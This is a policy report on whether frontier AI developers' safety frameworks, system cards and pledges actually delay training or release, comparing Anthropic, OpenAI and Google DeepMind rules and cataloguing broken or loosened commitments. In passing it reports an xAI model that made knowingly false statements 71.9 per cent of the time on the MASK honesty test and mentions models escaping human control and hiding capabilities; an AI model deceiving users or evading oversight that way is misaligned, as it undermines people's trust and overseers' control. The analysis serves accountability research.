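# Do AI Developers' Catastrophic-Risk Disclosures and Governance Commitments Slow Deployment?

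## What do developers disclose and promise, and what would count as a constraint?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. They sell access to their models and warn publicly that later versions could help someone build a biological weapon, break into critical computer systems or escape human control. Since September 2023, a dozen companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they assess severe risks from their models and what they will do about them. Many frameworks rest on if-then commitments: if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, then the developer must have stated safeguards in place before it continues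 to develop or release the model.

People disagree about whether these disclosures and commitments change what AI companies do. An executive can sincerely warn of catastrophic risk and still launch a model the next day, and a rule that looks strict may require only what the company would have done anyway. Judging their effect requires knowing how a model gets from training to the public and defining what it would mean for a rule to have held a model back.

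### From training run to public release

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from a panel of government nominees, divides development into six stages. The developer first collects and cleans data, then pre-trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. The developer then combines the model with filters, search tools and an interface, deploys the finished system, and monitors and updates it after release. In practice the stages overlap.

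Training is the earliest stage at which a developer can stop. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run remained on hold.

The next point comes before the company's own staff start to use the model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Employees often work with versions that have fewer safeguards than the public ones, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and they may let a model read private code or start training runs. Much of this work goes into building the next model, so postponing a public launch while researchers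 keep using the model slows a company's sales more than its research. Some developers check a model at this point. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic ran a new 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour before letting its staff use the model more widely as an agent.

Developers can release a model to outsiders in stages. Mythos Preview went only to selected partners, for defensive security work. OpenAI began with businesses when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). General release, when anyone may sign up, usually comes last. Even then, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can narrow access or withdraw it. A developer that publishes the weights, the numbers that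 make up a trained model, can no longer do this because it cannot recall the copies.

"Deployment" may refer to several dates for one model. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests and their results. The general public still could not use the model at that point.

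### What the companies publish, and for whom

In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House, among other things, to test their models before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted four later signatories and twelve published frameworks. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Companies also disclose through several other channels, and the power to enforce their commitments varies widely.

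| Channel | What it contains | Main audience | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Company policy on severe risks, often with if-then commitments | Public, staff, governments | The company's own officers and board; public authorities where a law obliges the company to comply |
| System card | Safety tests of one model | Researchers, customers, press | Nobody, beyond what disclosure laws require |
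| Risk report | Periodic argument about how large the catastrophic risk from a company's models is | Public, staff, board, outside reviewers | The company's own officers and board |
| Summit pledges (White House 2023, Seoul 2024) | Joint promises about testing and safety policies | Governments, press | Nobody |
| Investor filings | Risk factors, the list of what could harm the company and its investors | Investors | Securities regulators and courts, if the statements mislead |
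| Legally required reports | Published frameworks, incident reports, confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Regulators, in part the public | Public authorities, chiefly through fines |
| Executives' public warnings | Speeches, interviews, open letters | Public, lawmakers, staff, rivals | Nobody |

System cards are usually published too late for readers to affect the deployment decision. OpenAI dated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) 3 September, the day the rollout began, and revised parts of it six days later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, rather than with each new model. The chief executive and a designated internal officer approve the report and decide what to do about deployment, and they ordinarily inform the board afterwards.

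California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, so breaking a promise in it can be illegal. But each company still chooses its own thresholds and can leave its most ambitious promises out of the legally required document. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and covers its statutory duties in separate documents.

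Regulators learn little about how developers use their models internally. Kwon and Casper found that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act call for quarterly summaries of internal use but not the underlying test data, and that neither law provides for independent verification. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that companies report the capabilities and usage of internally deployed models, the safety mitigations around them and their governance. A dated record of usage would probably be the most useful of these for measuring delay, since it would show when staff got access to a model that had not yet been released to the public.

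Executives' warnings reach the most people but don't oblige the company to do anything. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described how, by August 2026, the frontier companies had all adopted the word "pacing" for what they wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases or giving selected partners access first, but neither was stopping.

### When a rule binds

A rule or statement is a binding constraint if, without it and with everything else unchanged, the developer would have trained, used or released a model sooner or more widely.

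How strict a rule sounds has little bearing on whether it constrains a company. A ban on releasing untested models does not bind a company whose customers would refuse an untested model. A restriction on release also does not prove that a rule caused it. Anthropic said it kept Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking abilities, not because of its safety framework's requirements, so the framework did not bind under the counterfactual test. In a log of changes to the framework, Anthropic (2026) adds that it remains free to pause development even where the framework does not require a pause.

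Rules may delay a model's launch, but they may also have three distinct effects without changing the launch date. They may reduce the number of users, change the model, or add costs.

OpenAI's suspended training run is an example of a later date, whatever the cause. The clearest example of both fewer users and a changed model is Anthropic's June 2026 release of one new model in two configurations. A small number of trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, and everyone else got Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model. Cost is harder to see from outside, but OpenAI has given one figure. Its monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute (the compute used to run a trained model) that it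 monitors.

Under the definition above, a rule is binding only if it delays a release or reduces who can use the model. Some cases are hard to classify. The public got Fable 5 in June without the model's full abilities in biology or hacking, so the release of those abilities was narrow. A costly rule can also cause delay when chips are scarce, because a company cannot train on the chips it uses for monitoring. OpenAI reported that its tighter security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

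There is better evidence that frameworks change models than that they delay their release. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out through testing that their new models would help someone make biological weapons, so they added protections and released the models (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*). Anthropic (2026) judged that it had put its safeguards in place "at reasonable costs". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's framework, goes further in a personal essay of February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He believes that without something very like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant as they are to jailbreaks, the tricks users employ to get around safeguards. He is well placed to make this counterfactual claim, but he also has a stake in the policy's reputation.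 In the same essay, written six months before OpenAI announced its pause, he said he did not believe that any frontier company would unilaterally slow down by a significant amount because of a policy of this kind. That judgement deserves more trust, since it does the policy no credit.

Safeguards can bring a release forward. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs, told Fortune that the company released Fable 5 when it did largely because it had grown more confident in its guardrails (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). The guardrails gave the public access sooner than if Anthropic had kept such a model for its partners, but building them may have delayed the release compared with a world in which nobody worried about misuse. Whether a safeguard delayed a model therefore depends on the comparison, which company statements seldom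 specify.

### Why release dates reveal so little

Developers choose their own launch dates and often announce them only at the last moment, so outsiders have no timetable to measure delays against. A late launch also tends to have several causes. While its safety team was still running tests, the company may also have been short of chips, found a software fault or waited for a rival's launch to pass.

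Models that are never released are even harder to study. A public release leads to user reports, press coverage and independent research. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of these unless the company chooses to disclose it. Abandoning a dangerous model halfway through training because of a rule would be the strongest effect a rule could have, but people outside the company may well never hear of it. They may also never hear of models that a company dropped because they performed poorly. Counting only the visible cases could therefore understate or overstate the effect of rules.

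The companies' own explanations help less than one would like. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer which delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival, which is a reason to cut the testing short. But caution can also be good advertising. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *Behold Mythos!* that some observers took Anthropic's emphasis on safety as an effort to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology. (The article itself found the split between the two versions reasonable.)

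An on-time release is also ambiguous, since the model may have been below every threshold or the company may have been reluctant to find that it wasn't. Karnofsky writes that under the old version of Anthropic's framework, he felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, because a different finding would have required the company to pause or slow down alone. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

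A system card can show that a developer added a safeguard without showing whether the safeguard delayed release. Suppose a company called Larkfield privately plans to release a model on 15 April but releases it on 27 May. Its system card reports that the model crossed a threshold for biological weapons and that Larkfield added a filter, as its framework requires. If everything else was ready in April and the filter took until 27 May, the rule caused the whole delay. But the filter may have been ready in April, and engineers may have spent the six weeks fixing a fault that crashed long conversations. Or the model and the filter may both have been ready, but the marketing department moved the launch to the company's own conference in late May because a rival's launch was filling the news, and the chief executive told reporters that Larkfield was taking its time over safety. The system card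 could be identical in all three cases.

The arithmetic is simple for someone who has the internal schedule. If the tasks run side by side, the release waits for whichever finishes last:

release date = the latest of (filter ready, fault repaired, launch event)

The delay due to the rule is the actual release date minus the date the model would have been released if the filter had not been required. Suppose the engineers repaired the fault on 13 May, the filter was ready on 27 May and marketing had no preference. The rule then accounts for two of the six weeks. If the repair and the filter both took until 27 May, removing either one would not change the release date, so by this measure neither caused any delay. Philosophers call this overdetermination. One then also has to ask whether the rule alone would have held the model back, and here it would have.

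Larkfield's managers could answer all this from their project records. An outsider would need at least the planned date and the date each task was finished, and a system card normally includes neither.

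## What do the companies' own frameworks require before release?

Larkfield's framework plainly required a filter. Real frameworks leave more questions open, including how good a safeguard has to be and who judges it when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have answered these questions differently, and Anthropic has changed its answers since it published the first such framework in 2023.

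### From a capability test to a release decision

An if-then commitment has six steps. The company tests the model's abilities, compares them with a threshold, adds the required safeguards, judges the remaining risk, decides what to do and publishes an account. Suppose Larkfield adopts Anthropic's rule on known kinds of biological weapon and applies it to a new model.

The developer's testers start with quick tests of biological knowledge, and they should try as hard as a real attacker would to draw out the model's abilities. They then compare the results with the threshold, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines as the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

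No number defines "significantly", and tests seldom settle whether a model meets that standard. By February 2026, Anthropic found that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests doesn't prove that a model could help a novice complete the laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic added the safeguards despite this uncertainty, and Larkfield does the same.

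Larkfield now has to stop attackers from misusing the model and thieves from copying its weights. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for four layers of protection against misuse. Access controls reserve less restricted versions for vetted users. Classifiers, models trained to spot dangerous content, check each request and score the answer while the main model is still writing it. A slower system scans conversations afterwards and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model for analysis. Finally, staff look for new jailbreaks and retrain the classifiers to block them.

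Some attackers will still get through, so Larkfield has to judge the remaining risk. If 500 people try to misuse the model in a year and the safeguards stop 98 per cent of them, ten will succeed in getting past the safeguards. If the model raises each one's chance of carrying out an attack by one in a thousand, it adds roughly a 1 per cent chance of an attack that year. Anthropic expects to be able to argue strongly that such users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Neither company sets a numerical threshold, so two careful people could agree on the 1 per cent estimate but disagree about whether Larkfield may release the model.

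Larkfield's executives then decide whether to release the model, hold it until engineers improve the filter, or offer it only to vetted customers. Afterwards the company publishes its test results and reasoning.

A company that expects its model to reach the threshold can build the filter during training and avoid delaying the release. Anthropic hoped that a launch requirement would have a similar effect by pushing its staff to finish safeguards sooner.

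### Three frameworks compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

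| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt | An inadequate case for safety, but only if Anthropic leads clearly or all its close rivals have strong safeguards | Inadequate safeguards at High capability (stops release) or Critical capability (stops development too) | No approved safety case for a model at a critical capability level |
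| Training and internal use | Public analysis of the riskiest internal models; any halt covers development | Safeguards during development at Critical capability | Review of large-scale internal use at the levels for automating AI research |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and trustees | Company leadership, on the advice of a safety group | An internal governance body |
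| What the company publishes | Risk report every three to six months, plus analyses of much more capable models | Test results and reasoning for major releases | Descriptions of evaluations and safeguards |
| What happens if rivals are less careful | The promise to delay may never apply | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions | The company notes that security measures work fully only if the industry adopts them |

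OpenAI has the plainest rule for stopping. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says a High model "must have" sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet its Critical standard. Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, for its hacking abilities, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI writes the standard and judges whether it has met it, so the halt is less absolute than it sounds.

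Google DeepMind's rule applies to models that reach critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. An internal body must approve a safety case before the company can deploy such a model broadly, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas. A safety case is a documented argument that the risks are acceptable. Anthropic's current policy has no general rule of this kind. It promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals.

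Anthropic's reports must cover internally deployed models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Once the company decides that an internal model is this risky, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff can use the model in the meantime, so the requirement does not delay internal deployment. Google DeepMind (2025) went a little further by extending its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. OpenAI's practice now goes beyond its framework. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described isolated environments for research, along with alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment.

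All three companies leave the release decision mainly to insiders. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. The assessment *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed that version's new capability levels and stronger security standard, but criticised its thin governance section and reliance on internal judgement. Anthropic has an unusual rule for cases where its argument for going ahead rests largely on other companies' models posing similar risks anyway. To approve the risk report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then need the explicit consent of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect most of the board.

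Anthropic also promises to publish the most. In each risk report, it must present the evidence about each model covered and that model's safeguards, assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It can remove sensitive material but must disclose that it has done so. If the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk, an outside reviewer must see a fuller version. OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasons for major deployments, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. Google DeepMind describes its evaluations and safeguards on its *Frontier Safety* page.

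The clauses about competitors differ most in what happens when it is unclear what rivals are doing. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. If OpenAI can't confirm what the rival has done, its original requirements stay in place.

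Anthropic's clause, by contrast, requires the company to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors that have such a model, or are close to having one, can show they have contained the risk, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies if the evidence is poor, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met.

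Anthropic's policy allows but does not require it to delay when it has no clear lead and some competitors have not contained the risk. This would apply if Anthropic and two rivals were about to build equally capable models and one rival had weak safeguards. People worry most about this kind of close race with a careless rival.

### How Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause

Anthropic's framework once contained a much broader rule. The research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models.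 It had therefore promised to pause for safeguards without knowing what they would cost or whether one company could build them.

Three revisions in 2024 and 2025 loosened the details but kept the rule. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, replaced fixed tests with an overall argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also doubled the interval between full assessments to six months, because the shorter interval had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards under the old policy, but version 2.0 required only further evaluation. In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one.

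Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic argued that many people using a jailbreak posed a greater biological risk than a few employees capable of stealing the model. The argument is reasonable for biological risk, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first activated ASL-3 and had to meet the standard.

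Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. In explaining version 3.0, it credited the old policy with effects including better classifiers and similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It gave three reasons for the change. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others that a model had reached a threshold. Governments had moved slowly and shifted their focus to competitiveness. The policy's highest levels might require protections that no company could build alone. For the third reason, Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, on the security needed to keep the most capable state hackers from stealing a model. RAND judged this standard "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

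The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are much stricter, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. A footnote in version 2.0 already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, although the old policy is sometimes remembered as ignoring rivals altogether, and Anthropic's own account comes close to this. Version 3.0 turned the footnote's exception into the main structure of the policy.

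Risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap came to serve much of the old rule's purpose. A risk report presents an argument that outsiders can challenge. For instance, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) based its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, on eight claims, one of which was that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The roadmap lists public goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to find jailbreaks in its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Missing the deadline would have embarrassed the company but not obliged it to hold back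 a model.

Critics said that the company had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old promises in making important decisions. For example, someone who took a job at Anthropic because it had promised to stop could not get back the years spent there. Mowshowitz expected the new document to have some influence on the company but saw flexibility as the document's basic design principle.

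Anthropic's most direct reply is that it always meant the policy to be a living document. Readers therefore had notice that it could change, but this is a weak answer to those who assumed the central promise would survive any changes. Its argument about feasibility is better. If the required security was impossible, following the policy as written could have meant stopping indefinitely while competitors continued. Anthropic could also have defined the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of passing, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

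Holden Karnofsky's account suggests that the old rule had another weakness, because it created pressure to declare models safe. A policy that lets a company report high risk and continue may produce more honest reports. But the pressure also supports the critics, because it suggests that the old rule was close to constraining the company. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels. By changing the rule then, the company avoided violating it, and nobody found out whether it would have paused.

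### What has changed since version 3.0

Anthropic amended the policy four times in the next five months. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose its redactions, but it also limited the full report, which all staff with regular clearance could previously read, to a group of at least 200 employees.

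Two of the amendments changed thresholds. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, a model crosses it if it can substitute for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The new threshold covers smaller catastrophes but requires a more specific ability, so it is hard to call it simply stricter or looser.

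Anthropic has had more difficulty defining the threshold for automating AI research. Version 3.0 of its policy set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress into one, but it was unclear whether this meant faster progress or more productive researchers. Version 3.1 specifies that it means faster progress. In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, which multiplies the effective scale of training by nine. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled if the effective scale grows 81-fold in one year.

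Version 3.4 made the threshold harder to cross, even when AI does a large share of the work. The pace of progress must now also be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic reached before AI contributed significantly. Suppose that the old ninefold pace would have slowed to threefold without AI, because other sources of progress were running out, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, since ninefold progress equals two successive threefold gains (3 × 3 = 9). Anthropic has still not crossed the threshold, because the pace is no faster than before. Anthropic added the condition because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace gives little sign of that.

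Even so, the company reached the threshold within months. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus, the document it must file before selling shares to the public. On 10 November 2026, the company stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged, though not with certainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed.

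In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of the report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Because the threshold is a factor of 2, small choices about measurement can determine whether the models crossed it. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not done so by then.

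The November finding shows how much the rewrite changed. Under version 2.2, a dramatic acceleration of AI research triggered required safeguards, and Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate ones. Under version 3.4, reaching the threshold calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, alignment assessments, better testing of safeguards, and public reports on all of them. Anthropic does not have to finish any of this before it trains its next model. Its promise to delay still depends on what it knows about its competitors.

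Anthropic said in its 2 November filing that it was considering a further policy change to ensure that humans stay in control of frontier model development, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). The company added that it did not intend to let Claude design and develop frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight. A rule requiring such oversight could directly restrict internal deployment, which the present policy does only in the two competitor cases.

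### What scores of framework texts measure

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published a systematic comparison of twelve companies' frameworks, scoring each against 65 weighted criteria. The best framework earned 35 per cent of the available marks, the worst earned 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

A weighted score is the sum of each criterion's mark multiplied by its weight, divided by the highest possible sum. It lets readers compare long documents and find gaps they might otherwise miss. But if a company deleted a rule on halting development worth three percentage points and gained three by promising better reports, its score would stay the same. The marks on halting rules therefore matter more than the total when judging whether a framework would delay release.

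The scores also measure only what companies have written down. A company could score well for a detailed rule and then ignore it, while one with a vague document could still stop a training run. OpenAI's new monitoring in August 2026 and Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public both went beyond the companies' frameworks, so scores based only on those documents would have missed them. Low scores still matter for accountability, because outsiders cannot catch a company breaking a rule it never wrote, and a company with a vague framework may therefore show fewer violations than one with a precise framework.

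The ranking is also out of date. When METR listed the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Anthropic's was at version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's at 3.0. Both companies have since replaced those versions, and OpenAI is rewriting its framework. Anthropic's new version would be hard for any method to score, because it improved what the company reports but removed the general rule that could have made the company stop.

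## Have developers kept their promises?

Researchers and campaigners have also checked what companies do after they make a promise. The most detailed check covers the pledges that companies began making to the White House in July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that signed. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether outsiders had tested a company's models by attacking them. For each indicator, they gave a company one point if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 76 per cent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

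The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 77 per cent. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13 per cent.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent. They could earn one point for each of three measures: describing how they protect the weights, having a programme to detect insider threats and limiting which staff have access. Eleven companies earned none, and the best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, earned two each. Some of this silence is defensible, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help someone steal the weights and because some signatories hardly develop models. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not show that a company broke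 its promise.

High marks can also be misleading. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many companies got full marks because they made no models that produce either. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. A company that wants to sell a model will describe its abilities even if it hasn't promised the White House that it would.

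None of the 30 indicators measures whether a company held back a model. Larkfield could test its model while its engineers finished the product, publish the results, launch on the day it had always planned and still score 100 per cent. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report how they met each commitment, and in particular whether it changed what they did.

More recent grades are no better. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which relied on a panel of independent reviewers. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments.

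An overall grade may not show how a company failed. The company may have broken a commitment, worded it so loosely that nobody could prove a breach, or rewritten it before it applied.

### Rules that companies broke

The clearest breaches involve dates and numbers. The companies that signed the Seoul pledge promised to publish their safety frameworks in time for the next summit, in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that month that companies had fallen short. Elon Musk's company xAI had published a draft that consisted largely of placeholders. Its fuller version appeared in August, six months late, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the same group. She gives no explanation from xAI for the delay. Based on the count in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, at least eight signatories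 still had no published framework in December 2025.

xAI's August framework contained an unusually clear rule. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models make statements they have reason to believe are false. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. The company said that the threshold did not apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher answers that honesty matters more in a model that acts on a user's behalf, since such a model has more opportunity to escape control. Whatever one thinks of that, xAI could have written an exception for coding models into the framework a week earlier. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent, one point under the limit.

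This is about the strongest evidence of a breach available, and it exists only because xAI set a numerical threshold and published its score.

Companies have also released models without first publishing their safety documents. The White House signatories promised public reports on their most powerful new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the March version experimental, although the public could already use it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI's defence is stronger than Google's because the original pledge covered only models more powerful than any then on the market.

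Both companies released their models without waiting for the cards, so the promise to publish cards cannot have delayed either launch. A late card doesn't prove that the company tested the model late, though. Google may have finished its tests before the launch and been slow to write them up.

### Rules too loose to break

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts may be true. The White House pledge required companies to test their models but set no minimum time, so OpenAI could shorten its tests substantially and still keep the promise.

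OpenAI's release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 led to a dispute over a loose rule in its Preparedness Framework. It was the first model OpenAI classified as having High capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher reads the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for models with this classification. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

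OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only when a model could also work on its own for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. According to Fortune (2026), the group also argued that OpenAI could not show the new model lacked autonomy, because an older, weaker OpenAI model already led the public tests of autonomous work.

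OpenAI's reading would leave the rule with very little force. If safeguards are required only when a model has a certain ability, and the company cannot measure that ability, nobody can show that the safeguards were required. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model. This argument is hard to rebut because OpenAI wrote the rule, knew that the model had High capability, and could have amended the text first.

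Google faced a similar complaint the same month. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released a version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with visual puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. When asked again, Google said it had carried out additional evaluations, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model.

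If she is right, users had a new frontier model for seven days while Google pointed them to tests of the previous one. But Google may well have done the extra tests in time, in which case it kept its promise to evaluate the model but failed to disclose the tests. A higher score on puzzles is also weak evidence of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. However, the rule covers performance in general, and it is hard to see what would count as a material increase if more than doubling the score does not.

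Anthropic avoids some of these disputes by putting its legal duties in a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It published the framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. According to Gallagher, the framework defines levels of risk but does not bind the company to any particular safeguard at each level. She expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because the framework is easy to comply with. A perfect compliance record would therefore be almost no evidence of whether Anthropic had ever held back a model.

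### Rules that companies rewrote

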